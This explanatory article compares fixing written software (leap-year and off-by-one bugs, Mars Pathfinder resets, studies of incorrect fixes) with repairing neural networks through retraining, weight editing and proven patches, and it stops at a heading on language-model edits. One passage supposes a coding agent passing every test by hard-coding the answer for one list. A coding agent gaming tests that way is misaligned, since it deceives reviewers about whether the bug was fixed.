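# Fixing unwanted behaviour in written software and in neural networks

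## Written programs, trained networks and what counts as a fault

Correcting a computer system means changing it so that it stops doing something its developers or users do not want. Programmers have always corrected conventional software by rewriting the instructions that people wrote for it. The behaviour of a neural network, the kind of system behind current image recognition and chatbots, depends on a very large set of numbers. A training program adjusts these numbers until the network's outputs match a body of examples well enough. Nobody writes the numbers, and a developer cannot read them like instructions, which explains most of the differences between repairing networks and repairing conventional software.

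### A date and a photograph

Kästner (2025), in *Machine Learning in Production*, a textbook on building software around learned components, uses as an example a small function called next_date. It takes a year, a month and a day and returns the following day in the Gregorian calendar. Suppose a programmer writes it on the assumption that every fourth year is a leap year (the sign % gives the remainder after division):

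```
leap = (year % 4 == 0)
```

For 28 February 2028 the function returns 29 February, which is right. For 28 February 2100 it returns 29 February 2100, a day that will not exist, because the Gregorian calendar drops the leap day in century years unless 400 divides them. A developer who hears of this can open the source code, the text of instructions that the programmer wrote, find the line and change it:

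```
leap = (year % 4 == 0 and year % 100 != 0) or year % 400 == 0
```

Anyone who knows the calendar rule can check the new line by reading it. The line is correct for 2000, 2100 and years that nobody will ever test.

Suppose an image classifier, a network that gives each photograph a label such as "lorry" or "bridge", does well on clear days and badly in fog. *MoireDB* (2025) notes that bad weather, blur and noise can sharply reduce the accuracy of image recognition models, even when people can still recognise the picture easily. The developer can inspect this system too, but the code that runs the network does little besides multiply and add, and it does the same sums for a foggy photograph as for a clear one. The network distinguishes a lorry from a bridge using its weights, the learned numbers, of which there are often many millions. The developer can print and overwrite any weight, but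 nothing marks which ones cause the errors in fog. The developer can more readily understand and change the photographs, their labels, the training program and its settings.

### How training sets the weights

Training usually starts from random weights. The training program runs the network on a batch of photographs, compares the outputs with the correct labels and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs get worse. It then calculates the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Next it takes a gradient step, setting new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient, where the learning rate is a small number that the developer picks. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.80 with a gradient of 2.0 becomes 0.78. The program repeats this process with further batches for thousands or millions of steps.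 Nobody enters a rule about lorries, and whatever lowers the loss stays in the weights, whether or not anybody intended it.

This kind of training, in which each example has a label that serves as the target, is called supervised learning. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, are usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, the target is the next word (or fragment of a word) in an enormous body of text, so nobody has to write labels. The resulting model continues text fluently but doesn't reliably do what a user asks. Supervised fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a much smaller set of requests paired with good answers.

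Reinforcement learning works without a target answer. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 144 papers, describes it as learning which actions bring the most reward in an environment. For a language model, the action is usually an answer. The model produces several answers, a reward signal scores them, and the update makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

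Image classifiers often go through a version of the first two stages. A developer takes weights that someone else trained on a large general collection of images and fine-tunes them on photographs of lorries and bridges. Every stage changes the same weights, so an odd behaviour in the finished model may come from any stage, or from two together, and the weights contain no record of which.

### Failure, fault and specification

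The standard vocabulary predates modern neural networks. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that leads to the failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of the error. A fault can lie dormant for years. The leap-year line is faulty as soon as the programmer types it, but it causes no trouble until someone asks about the end of February in a year like 2100. That date is then a failure input, an input on which the system is known to behave wrongly.

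Whether an output is wrong depends on a specification, a statement of what the system should do. For next_date, a two-sentence specification determines the right answer for every possible input. Nobody would accept a version that got 99% of dates right. A specification can also be faulty. If the customer wanted the Hebrew calendar, as Kästner supposes, the program is useless even though it meets its specification. Avižienis and colleagues count this as a failure too.

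The classifier has no comparable text. "Return what the photograph shows" names the task but doesn't specify which outputs are right. Kästner argues that developers use machine learning because they cannot write the rules down, and recommends dropping the term "model bug". In Kästner's view, a model that labels 90% of its test cases correctly may be a good one, and it should be judged by whether it fits its use, not rejected for one wrong prediction. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, define a bug as any imperfection that causes a gap between existing and required behaviour. They look for bugs in the data, the learning program and the framework (the library of ready-made training code).

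The two positions are closer than they look. Kästner is surely right that a stray error, such as a classifier mistaking one lorry in ten thousand for a bus, may have no cause that anyone could find or would want to fix. The errors on foggy photographs are different because they share a condition, and a developer can say what the classifier should do in that condition. Kästner's own book describes a way to do this, using a partial specification that relates two outputs to each other. In this case, the label should stay the same when fog is added to a picture, which a tester can check without knowing the correct label.

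Before a search for a fault makes sense, somebody has to decide which conditions the network should handle and what output would be correct in them. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) reports tests in simulated fog of vision-language models, networks that answer questions about pictures. Pooled accuracy varied by only 2.2 percentage points across the five fog levels of ImageNet-C, a standard set of corrupted images, but by 55.4 points across a range of fog modelled on physical visibility. At the dense end of that range, the models did no better than chance. A developer who ran only the standard test would therefore record almost no failures. In fog thick enough to hide a lorry from people as well, the correct output may be no label at all.

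### Where the fault may lie

A wrong output is a failure in both written programs and neural networks. When next_date gives one, the search for the cause begins in its code. But Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues (2019) point out in *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* that bug-free code can still produce a network that misbehaves, because of a badly set training parameter or an unrepresentative training set. They classified 375 faults from code repositories, the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and interviews with 20 researchers and practitioners.

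Missing data is the obvious possible cause in the fog case, and it can be tested fairly directly by adding foggy images, retraining and comparing the results. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) describes such a comparison for a network that finds drones in pictures. Training on equal parts clear and artificially fogged images raised the network's score in moderate fog by 0.320 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is good evidence that the lack of such images caused the fault there. In the heaviest fog, the baseline network scored 0.545 lower than in clear skies, and training with fogged images recovered only 0.071 of that loss. Something else must account for most of that failure, perhaps that the pictures show too little of the drone for the network to find it.

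When labels are wrong, training can work as intended and still produce a network that fails. If the people who labelled the foggy photographs guessed, a network that reproduces their guesses has learned what was in the data. Developers often collect labels from strangers paid online or from rough automatic rules. Stanford DAWN's *Using Provenance to Debug Training Data for Software 2.0* gives the example of several rules for recognising street addresses that all draw on one database. Because the rules make the same mistakes, a procedure that treats them as independent counts each mistake several times.

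The fault can also be in the loss function or the reward. Humbatova and colleagues interviewed a developer who needed a more balanced loss function because the existing one produced a network that predicted one class very well and the others poorly. In reinforcement learning, a reward that favours long answers will produce long answers, whether or not they are good.

The training program itself can also contain ordinary programming mistakes, which do not always stop it from running. Another interviewee had loaded data with its dimensions in the wrong order, but the program ran anyway, and the interviewee never understood how. According to *Deep4ge* (2026), such faults tend to show up as silent symptoms during training rather than as error messages. The paper therefore provides 14,227 recorded training runs across seven categories of fault, so that researchers can learn to identify the cause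 of a fault from how training progresses.

Written bug reports give a skewed picture of faults in neural networks. In the tally by Humbatova and colleagues, "not enough training data" came up 14 times in interviews and never in the repositories or on the forum. "Wrong labels" came up 12 times in interviews and once in the written sources. Arrays of the wrong shape, which typically halt a program with an error message, came up more often in the written sources (21 times) than in interviews (5 times). Their explanation is that asking on a forum rarely solves a training problem. Twenty interviews from 2019 cannot establish how common each fault is today, but they suggest that a count of bug reports will miss many data faults.

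It is more useful to define a fault as the underlying cause of unwanted behaviour, whether or not anyone is to blame. *TopoMap* (2025) cites Humbatova and colleagues' definition of a deep learning fault as an inadequacy that stems from a human mistake in development or training, which seems too narrow. A team that trains a classifier on photographs from a dry summer, for a product meant for summer use, has made no mistake. The classifier still fails in November because the photographs contained no fog.

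The words "adjudged or hypothesized" in the older definition matter more for networks than for programs, because a suspected fault can take longer to confirm in a network. A programmer can confirm a suspicion about the leap-year line in seconds by changing it and running the function again. Zhang and colleagues observe that low accuracy in a learned model typically results from the data, learning program and framework together. To confirm a suspicion about any of these, a developer may have to train the network again.

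### Training as compilation

In his 2017 essay "Software 2.0", Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Tesla, described training neural networks as a form of programming. Willison (2022) reproduces the essay's central passage. In Software 1.0, people write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that runs. In Software 2.0, the source code consists of the dataset, which defines the desirable behaviour, and the network's architecture, which leaves the weights to be filled in. Training "compiles the dataset into the binary", which is the finished network. Most of the programmer's work becomes collecting and cleaning labelled data. Full Stack Deep Learning's *Andrej Karpathy (Tesla)* (2019), a set of course notes, says that "2.0 programmers" label data, while "1.0 programmers" maintain the tools that display the dataset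 and flag examples with doubtful labels.

The comparison between training data and source code helps developers decide where to look for a fault. A programmer repairs next_date by editing its source code rather than its machine instructions, and a developer whose classifier fails in fog will usually do better to start with the photographs than with the weights. The comparison also implies that data should be tested as code is, and Stanford DAWN's *Debugging Training Data for Software 2.0* (2018) interprets it this way.

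The analogy between training and compiling breaks down because a dataset doesn't define what a network should do on every input. The definition of a programming language fixes what each statement means, and a compiler has to produce machine instructions that behave as that meaning requires on every input. When a compiler fails to do this, the definition lets us identify the failure as a bug. A dataset of photographs gives the right outputs only for the photographs it contains, so training has no such meaning to preserve. Many different settings of the weights fit those photographs but give different outputs for others. Which settings training produces depends on factors such as the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

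Stanford DAWN's checklist describes a classifier that grades bone tumours from X-rays. If most examples of one grade come from the arm, the network can learn features of the arm instead of the tumour. An arm detector and a tumour detector would both fit that dataset quite well, and the dataset doesn't show which one its developers intended. Training may also leave the network wrong on some training examples, because it lowers the average loss rather than the loss on every example.

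Karpathy conceded part of this in his essay. Boykis (2017), in a critical reply, quotes his warning that such systems can "silently fail" by adopting biases from their training data. She thinks the best way to understand software is to know how people wrote it and to have the source code to change. This is a serious objection to comparing the dataset to source code, because if the comparison held, a careful reader could work out what the network will do from the dataset, and no one can do that.

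Karpathy's wording is more careful in a later passage, from November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025). He writes that developers specify an objective, such as classification accuracy or a reward function, and gradient descent (the repeated gradient step) searches the space of possible programs for a network that does well on it. The search selects only for a good score on the objective. Kästner compares machine learning to the stage of a software project at which someone interviews customers and infers from their various wishes what the program should do. Both infer a general rule from particular cases, and the rule can fit poorly if the cases were few or one-sided.

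On either of these accounts, changing the training data gives a developer less control over behaviour than changing the code. After correcting the leap-year line, a programmer knows from the rules of the language what the function will return for 2100. But a developer who adds a thousand foggy photographs and retrains the network has to test it to find out how it handles another foggy photograph.

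## Fixing written software by stopping it and editing the code

The leap-year fault in next_date is easy to correct because anyone who knows the calendar can see it by reading the line. Most faults are harder to find. In a million-line program, every line can look reasonable while the output is wrong, so the programmer has to work back from the output to its cause. Programmers usually do this by making the program fail again, halting it partway and looking at what it has computed so far.

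### The debugging cycle

The Python function below should return the largest number in a list of temperature readings. Python counts positions in a list from 0, and range(1, n) gives the whole numbers from 1 up to but not including n.

```
def largest(readings):
    best = readings[0]
    for i in range(1, len(readings) - 1):
        if readings[i] > best: best = readings[i]
    return best
```

Suppose a user complains that a weather page gave the day's high as 7 degrees when the thermometer had reached 9. The programmer first reproduces the failure by finding an input for which the function that computes the high always returns the wrong answer. The complaint doesn't include one, so the programmer tries a few. The function correctly returns 9 for [3, 9, 7] and [9, 3, 7], but it returns 7 for [3, 7, 9]. The programmer turns this last case into a test that checks whether the function returns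 9.

Next the programmer sets a breakpoint on the fourth line, marking it as a place where a debugger (a program for inspecting other programs) will halt the run. In compiled programs, the debugger typically replaces the machine instruction at that point with one that transfers control to the debugger, then restores the original when the programmer resumes the run. Here the run halts with i = 1, best = 3 and readings[1] = 7, all of which are correct. The programmer resumes the run and expects it to halt again with i = 2, but the function returns 7.

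So the comparison never reached the last reading, and the fault must be in the line that sets the values of i. The list has three readings, so the loop runs over range(1, 2), which contains only the number 1. Whoever wrote the line subtracted 1 in order to stop at the last position and forgot that range already leaves out its upper end. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. The correction removes the subtraction:

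```
    for i in range(1, len(readings)):
```

The programmer reruns the failing test, which now gives 9, and then runs the regression tests, a stored collection of cases that the old version handled correctly. These tests matter even for a function this small. Suppose the programmer had instead changed the second line so that best starts as the last reading. The failing test would pass, but the loop would skip the first reading, and [9, 3, 7], which used to give 9, would give 7. A stored test with a list like that would catch the regression before release. When all the tests pass, the team releases the new version and keeps the new test in the collection, in case a later edit brings the fault back.

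The method works because the function goes through the same states every time it gets the same input, and because the programmer chose what those states mean. The variable `best` is supposed to hold the largest reading so far, so a programmer who halts the run and finds 3 in it can tell whether 3 is right before the function returns.

### How programmers narrow the search

Programmers have halted programs to inspect them for nearly as long as stored programs have existed. In 1949, an early computer called the EDSAC started work at Cambridge. A programmer could stop it, step through a program one instruction at a time and watch the contents of its memory on a screen, but this tied up a machine that other people were waiting to use. Stanley Gill's 1951 paper, *The Diagnosis of Mistakes in Programmes on the EDSAC*, describes checking routines that carried out the suspect program's instructions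 one by one and printed a record as they went. The programmer could study this record, now called a trace, away from the machine.

Interactive debugging became practical on computers that one person could use alone for an hour. Around 1960, Thomas Stockham and Jack Dennis wrote a debugger called FLIT for the TX-0, an experimental computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A programmer at the keyboard could set breakpoints, examine memory using the names in the program, and change its contents. Current debuggers work in much the same way.

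A breakpoint only helps a programmer who has some idea where to put it. Program slicing, which Mark Weiser proposed in 1981, reduces the code the programmer has to consider. The programmer picks a variable at some point in the program, and a tool traces dependencies backwards, keeping every statement that could affect the variable's value, either directly or by deciding whether another statement runs. In `largest`, every line affects `best`, so the slice is the whole function. If the function were part of a ten-thousand-line program that also drew charts and sent emails, the slice would leave out most of that program. However, a tool that works from the program's text alone must keep every statement that might affect the value on any input, so slices of big programs can still be big. Dynamic slicing, developed later, keeps only the statements that affected the value in one particular run.

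Delta debugging shrinks the input that causes a failure instead. In the version that Andreas Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt published in 2002, a script runs the program on smaller and smaller parts of the input and keeps any part on which the program still fails. It stops when removing any single element makes the failure go away. A list of a thousand readings on which the function largest fails would shrink to two, the second larger than the first, and a programmer who saw that pair would look at the end of the list. In one of their case studies, a web page of 896 lines made the Mozilla browser crash, and the procedure reduced it to the one line responsible.

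The same idea works on a program's history, since most teams keep every past version of their code. If an old version passes a test and today's version fails it, with 1,000 changes in between, the programmer can test the version in the middle, rule out half of the changes and repeat. Ten tests are enough to find the change that caused the failure. Git, the most widely used system for keeping versions, has a command called bisect that automates this. Zeller applied delta debugging to the problem in 1999, when an upgrade to a debugger stopped another program from working with it. The upgrade had changed 178,000 lines, and his prototype found the one change responsible within a few hours.

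The change that such a search finds may be harmless in itself and only have exposed an existing mistake. For example, a new booking page might be the first code to call next_date with a date in 2100. Somebody still has to work out why the change matters. The search also needs a test that gives the same result each time, because one chance pass can make it continue in the wrong half of the history.

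### The Mars Pathfinder resets

Some failures are very hard to repeat. NASA's Mars Pathfinder landed on 4 July 1997, and within about a week the lander's computer began resetting itself. According to *Pathfinder Computer Takes A Little Break*, an Associated Press report in The Spokesman-Review, the second reset in just over three days interrupted the transmission of a panoramic picture early on a Monday morning. A NASA spokeswoman compared the lander's computer to a personal computer with too many things to do at once. As a stopgap, controllers planned to schedule its activities one at a time.

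*What really happened on Mars?* (Reeves, 1997) gives the fullest account of the cause. Glenn Reeves, who had led the lander's software team at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), wrote it that December to correct a version that was circulating by email. The lander's one processor ran many tasks in turn, each with a priority. The operating system, a commercial product named VxWorks, interrupted a task whenever a more urgent one was ready.

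The computer exchanged data with its instruments over a shared connection eight times a second. One task, bc_sched, set up each exchange, and another, bc_dist, distributed the data that came back. Both were among the highest-priority tasks. When bc_sched started its turn, it checked whether bc_dist had finished its work from the current cycle. If bc_dist had not finished, the software reset the computer.

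The task that gathered weather data had a much lower priority. Most tasks picked up their data from a shared area of memory, but this one received it as messages through a channel called a pipe. Part of the pipe's bookkeeping had a lock, which only one task can hold at a time, so that two tasks could not alter the same list at once. The resets happened when events fell in this order:

1. The weather task took the lock, which it needed only for a moment.
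2. Before it could release the lock, tasks of medium priority interrupted it.
3. bc_dist started, tried to send new weather data through the pipe and had to wait for the lock.
4. The medium-priority tasks kept the processor busy, so the weather task could not run and release the lock.
5. bc_sched started, found that bc_dist had not finished, and the computer reset.

Engineers call this priority inversion. An urgent task waits for less urgent ones even though it needs nothing from them. Each reset postponed the rest of the day's activities until the next day, but the lander kept the data it had already collected.

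At JPL, the team ran the same activities repeatedly on a copy of the system. The software included a tool that recorded events such as interrupts and the use of pipes, and the code already stopped the recording and printed it when this error occurred. The record was too long for the spacecraft to send to Earth, so the team had to reproduce the failure in the laboratory. Jones (1997) writes in *What really happened on Mars Rover Pathfinder*, the account that Reeves was correcting, that the last engineer left in the building reproduced a reset early one morning. Reeves writes in *Priority Inversion* (1999) that the whole job, from the first attempt to the diagnosis and a likely fix, took less than 18 hours. He recalled that the cause was obvious once the team had reproduced the failure.

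VxWorks already had an option that would fix the problem, called priority inheritance. With it on, a task that holds a lock temporarily takes on the priority of the most urgent task waiting for that lock. The weather task would then run ahead of the medium-priority tasks until it released the lock. Wind River Systems, which made VxWorks, had left the option off by default for this kind of lock to save processing time.

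Turning it on meant changing one stored value. But that value applied to every lock of the same kind that the software created afterwards, and the team had no easy way to change only the lock behind the resets. The engineers therefore had to find out whether the rest of the system would behave differently and how much slower it would run. Wind River's engineers concluded that the slowdown would be minimal and that the waiting mechanism would work as before as long as only one task ever waited on any one channel, which was true on Pathfinder. JPL analysed the effect on the other locks and tested the system extensively before sending the change.

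The team sent only the differences between the old software and the new, and a program on the lander checked and applied them. (Jones says the engineers sent a short program to an interpreter on board, but Reeves denies this.) *A Conversation with Glenn Reeves* (Dr. Dobb's, 1999) adds that the lander carried two copies of its control software, and that the team kept one of the originals while patching. If the new version had failed, the lander could have rolled back to a clean older one.

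According to the 24 July mission report in SpaceDaily's *Earth Invades Mars* (1997), the computer had not reset since the team sent the modified software three Martian days earlier. This alone is weak evidence that the fix worked, because the first two resets were also more than three days apart. The better reason to believe it worked is that the engineers knew the sequence of events that led to a reset and could explain why priority inheritance would interrupt that sequence.

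### Timing, interactions and incomplete tests

A breakpoint would have been little use on Pathfinder. Halting bc_dist for even an eighth of a second would have made it miss its deadline and caused the reset that an engineer was trying to study. In other programs, halting one task gives another task time to finish, and the failure disappears. Programmers call a fault that vanishes under inspection a heisenbug, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Tracing disturbs the timing less than halting, but recording events still takes time. JPL dealt with this by deliberately leaving its debugging tools in the flight software, following a rule that Reeves gives as "test what you fly and fly what you test".

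The fault came from the combination of the weather task's use of the pipe, Wind River's default setting and a heavy load of medium-priority work, so no single line was wrong in the way the line in largest is. The task used the pipe as intended, and Wind River had a sensible reason for its default. Reeves accepts that his team probably misunderstood how the pipe worked, since it had turned on the protection for other critical data but missed this case.

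When several parts combine to cause a failure, a team can often choose which one to change. Engineers can find the options by reading the code, but they still have to judge which is worth the risk. JPL might have kept the controllers' stopgap of running activities one at a time, which would have made resets less likely but slowed the science. Perhaps it could have rewritten the weather task to read from shared memory, as most of the other tasks did. In *The Design of Bug Fixes*, Murphy-Hill, Zimmermann and colleagues (2013) interviewed 40 engineers about choices like these. Among other questions, they examined whether a fix removes the cause or only covers a symptom, and how likely it is to introduce new bugs.

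Tests have a different weakness because they describe only part of what the software should do. None of the tests for `largest` covers an empty list, on which the function crashes because there is no first reading. Whether that is a failure depends on what its users expected, and nobody wrote that down. Pathfinder's engineers had tested much more carefully. *NASA tackles Pathfinder software glitch* (McHale, 1997) reports a JPL engineer's explanation that they had tested all the tasks at high rates, but not all at once. Data rates from the surface were then higher than the team had expected. The engineers had seen the problem before landing, but they could not reproduce it and gave priority to the landing software. This was reasonable, because a crash during the landing would have ended the mission, while a reset on the surface set it back by part of a day.

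Coding agents, which are language models that can run commands and edit files, now carry out much of the debugging cycle. Given a bug report, an agent can write a failing test, search the code, make an edit and run the regression tests, often without anyone setting a breakpoint. Incomplete tests matter more when nobody reads the edited code. For example, an agent could make every test for the function `largest` pass by adding a line that returns 9 whenever the list is exactly `[3, 7, 9]`. This is a good reason to have a person read the code, since they would reject that line immediately.

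### How often the correction is itself wrong

The special-case line and the earlier idea of starting from the last reading are both bad fixes. In *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?*, Gu, Barr and colleagues propose judging a fix by its coverage, the extent to which it handles all the inputs that trigger the bug, and its disruption, the extent to which it breaks behaviour that was right before. The special-case line has almost no coverage, since it corrects the result for one list but not for [3, 7, 10]. Starting from the last reading has full coverage, but it breaks the result for every list whose first reading is the highest.

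*How Do Fixes Become Bugs?* (Yin, Yuan and colleagues, 2011) is the best-known measurement of how often such mistakes reach users. The researchers examined samples of fixes for bugs found after release in three open-source operating systems (Linux, OpenSolaris and FreeBSD) and a commercial one that its vendor had developed over 12 years. For each incorrect fix, they looked at what kind of mistake the developer had made and what in the development process might explain it.

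At least 14.8% to 24.4% of the sampled fixes were incorrect and had affected users. The true share may be higher, because researchers can count a bad fix only after someone has noticed it. The figures aren't a rate for all software, since operating systems are among the hardest programs to repair and bugs that survive until release have already escaped the developers' own tests. They do show that experienced developers who can read and edit every line still get a substantial share of difficult corrections wrong.

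Concurrency bugs, which arise when several tasks run at once, were the hardest of the common types to fix correctly. Yin and colleagues found that 39% of the fixes for them were wrong. *Incorrect bug fixes* (2011), a blog post about the study, gives the example of a developer who adds a lock to stop two tasks from changing the same data at the same time. If each task then holds a lock that the other is waiting for, neither can continue. The post also reports that almost half of the incorrect fixes in the study had serious consequences.

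Yin and colleagues point to a lack of knowledge as a cause of incorrect fixes. Developers who had never edited the source files made 27% of them. That figure alone doesn't prove that unfamiliarity led to the mistakes, since newcomers may also have made many of the correct fixes. Still, the explanation is plausible, and the Pathfinder team acted as if it were true when it asked Wind River's engineers, who had written the locking code, to check the proposed change.

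Other estimates look lower, partly because they count different things. *Incorrect bug fixes* quotes Capers Jones, who collected software statistics for many years and estimated that roughly 7% of repairs introduce a new defect, and more than 20% do in very complex and badly structured programs. His figure leaves out repairs that fail to remove the old defect but don't add a new one. Gu and colleagues searched the bug databases of the open-source projects Ant, AspectJ and Rhino, and found that bad fixes made up as much as 9% of all bugs. This is a share of bugs, not of fixes, so it can't be compared directly with the other figures.

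A change that fixes one regression can introduce a second, and the fix for the second may introduce a third. *An Empirical Study of Regression Bug Chains in Linux*, by Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, examines such chains. The version history records each change separately, so a developer can trace a chain back to the edit that started it and, if nothing else works, undo that edit.

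## Whether a trained network can be edited like code

A programmer who corrects the loop in the function `largest` changes one line, and the rest of the weather program still works as before. A developer can overwrite a single weight in a network just as easily. Since about 2019, researchers have tried to repair networks by weight editing, which means changing selected weights, or adding a small component, to correct a behaviour without a general training run. The main reason to doubt that this can work as well as code editing is that a network's behaviour isn't located in any one place.

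### The argument from distributed weights

In its plainest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Editing code works because a programmer can trace a failure to a few lines and can tell what those lines do.
2. A network's behaviour on any input depends on many weights at once. The same weights serve many other inputs, and nobody wrote any of them to carry a meaning.
3. So no small edit to the weights will correct one behaviour and leave the rest alone.

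The claim about code is a little too strong. No single line caused the Pathfinder resets, and many fixes that programmers make are wrong. But code limits what an edit can affect. A change inside `largest` cannot alter the result of a function unconnected to it, and a programmer can find the connected functions by reading the code.

A simple neural network classifier uses the same weights for every photograph. Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, point out that changing even one weight can therefore affect the output on every input, so a repair may spoil a correct answer on an input that looks nothing like the one under repair. Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022), in *NeuRecover*, quote the slogan "Changing Anything Changes Everything" to describe this problem.

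The slogan is an exaggeration, because a weight can take part in every sum and still matter to only a few results. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) cites recent work in which harmful text generation in ordinary language models depended on a compact set of weights that a developer could remove. Removing an ability is easier than correcting one, though, because nothing has to replace it. Deleting the fog classifier's ability to label lorries would not help its developer, who wants it to label them correctly.

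The argument is weakest in the step to its conclusion. Suppose a network has a million weights and ten classes, and its developer has stored 10,000 cases that must not change. Keeping all ten scores fixed for each case puts roughly 100,000 conditions on the edit. With a million weights to adjust, some small edit will usually meet them all and also correct the failure. However, these conditions do not protect cases the developer did not store, and experiments are needed to measure how badly real edits damage those.

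### Searching for new values of suspicious weights

Arachne, an early tool by Sohn, Kang and Yoo, searches for suspect weights much as a programmer searches for a suspect line of code. As Tokui and colleagues describe it, Arachne runs the failure inputs through the network and computes two numbers for each weight in the last layer. These are the gradient of the loss and the weight multiplied by the signal that reaches it, which measures how much the weight contributed to the output. Arachne keeps the weights with the largest gradients, then drops any that another candidate beats on both measures.

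The tool then searches for better values for the chosen weights using particle swarm optimisation. It starts with many candidate settings. In each round, every candidate moves partly towards the best setting it has found so far and partly towards the best found by any candidate. A setting scores well if it corrects many failure inputs and preserves the answers on a random sample of inputs that the network already got right.

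Arachne chooses its weights by looking only at failures, so it may well pick ones that correct answers also depend on. NeuRecover, which Tokui and colleagues built at Fujitsu, tries to avoid this by using the training history, rather as git bisect uses old versions of a program. It compares the weights after the last pass through the training data with those from the pass before. Some images went from right to wrong between the two, and others went from wrong to right. NeuRecover selects weights that changed a lot and affected the first group of images, and it excludes those that affected the second. It then runs a similar search with this score, in which the loss terms reward confident correct answers:

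```
score =     (share of failures corrected + 1) / (loss on failures + 1)
      + a * (share of right answers kept + 1) / (loss on right answers + 1)
```

A developer who cares most about regressions raises the number a.

Tokui and colleagues tested both tools on held-out images, with three datasets and three network designs. They wrote their own version of Arachne because its code was unpublished. At worst, Arachne broke almost 40% of the answers that had been right, and NeuRecover broke 9.2%. But NeuRecover's repairs very slightly lowered the average accuracy of one network, which had labelled 8,088 of 10,000 test images correctly. On average, they corrected about 320 of its failures and broke about 330 correct answers. Retraining with the extra images corrected about 690 and broke about 410.

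NeuRecover did the least harm when the developers wanted to correct one particular confusion. When the task was to stop the same network mistaking cats for dogs, it broke 0.5% of correct answers, compared with 4.9% for retraining. But it corrected only 4.6% of the targeted failures, while retraining corrected 17.3%.

In *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025) asked whether a repair could avoid all regressions, since many customers expect the same of a network as of conventional software. They used a simplified version of NeuRecover on a network that sorts photographs of cars into seven classes, and tried 66 settings of the tool, ten times each. They found settings that caused no regressions on the test images for cars pictured from the front or back, but no such settings for partly hidden cars. When they required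 no regressions on either the training or the test images, the tool corrected hardly any failures, sometimes one and sometimes none, and some runs barely changed the weights.

These results fit the argument from distributed weights fairly well. Better localisation greatly reduced the damage, but the least damaging tools also tended to be the least effective at correcting the unwanted behaviour.

### Patches that come with a proof

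Fu and Li's method, REASSURE, leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small network beside them. It works for networks built with ReLU, an operation that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. For a given input, each neuron (a unit that adds up weighted signals) is therefore either on or off. All inputs that produce the same pattern of on and off neurons form a linear region, within which the whole network is equivalent to one linear formula.

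Fu and Li illustrate the method with a network that has two inputs between 0 and 1, and whose output should lie between 0 and 2:

```
z1 = x1 + 2*x2 - 1
z2 = 2*x1 - x2
output = ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2)
```

At (0.9, 0.9), z1 is 1.7 and z2 is 0.9, so the output is 2.6, which is too high. Both neurons are on, and throughout that region the network computes 3x1 + x2 − 1. REASSURE looks for the smallest linear correction p that brings every point of the region within the specification. One solution is p = (3 − 5x1 − 5x2)/7, which lowers the output at (0.9, 0.9) to about 1.74. (The correction printed in the paper, −x1/2 − x2/2, removes the excess but pushes the output below 0 near one corner of the region.)

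Adding p everywhere would disturb the other regions. REASSURE therefore builds a second piece, g, which equals 1 inside the region and drops to 0 a short distance outside it. With K at least as large as p ever gets, the patch is

```
patch = ReLU(p + K*g - K) - ReLU(-p + K*g - K)
```

Inside the region, g is 1, so the K terms cancel and the patch equals p. Where g is 0, both terms of the patch are 0 and the network's output doesn't change. The patch works much like an extra `if` branch in a program.

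Fu and Li prove that if g drops steeply enough, every input in the patched region meets the specification. Regions that don't touch the patched one keep exactly their old outputs, and neighbouring regions that met the specification still do. If adding a component counts as an "edit", the argument's conclusion is false, because a small edit can correct one failure and provably leave the outputs for distant inputs unchanged.

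The proof doesn't cover other inputs on which a person would say the network makes the same mistake. In Fu and Li's experiment on handwritten digits, the network got 98.0% of the test images right. They patched it for 100 of the images it got wrong, and accuracy rose to 99.0%. The test set contains 10,000 images, so the 100 patched images account for the entire gain, and the patches had no visible effect on the roughly 100 other failures. Fine-tuning on the same 100 images instead cut accuracy to 81.9%.

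A proof is more useful when people can write the specification as a range of inputs. Fu and Li also repaired a small network that advises pilots how to avoid a collision, given another aircraft's position and heading. Under one rule, the network should advise a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. They found 87 linear regions where the network broke this rule and patched them all. The patches caused no errors in the 79 regions they checked under the mirror-image rule.

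Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*, guarantee a rule of this kind by a different method. Their tool tries to prove that the network obeys the rule over a range of inputs. If the proof fails, the tool splits the range in half and tries each half. In a small range that still fails, it adjusts the outputs of the neurons most responsible until the proof succeeds. A gate then sends each input to the version of the network for its range. Success rates were about 95% to 98% on three groups of networks, and each repair took a few minutes.

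For pictures, the rule was that small changes to the pixels of a given image should not change its label. A developer could prove this for one photograph of a lorry in fog, but a photograph of the same lorry taken from one step to the left differs in nearly every pixel and would almost certainly fall outside the range the proof covers. Nobody knows how to write "all photographs of lorries in fog" as a set of limits on pixel values, so a proof of repair covers either a list of inputs or a region that somebody has defined.

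The guarantee is even weaker for large image networks. The calculation becomes too big if it starts from the pixels, so Fu and Li attach the patch to a late layer. The patch still corrects every listed image, but they can no longer prove that it leaves dissimilar images alone, because images that look different may produce similar signals in that layer. Patching 50 images reduced one such network's accuracy from 83.1% to 81.3%.

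### Closed-form edits to language models

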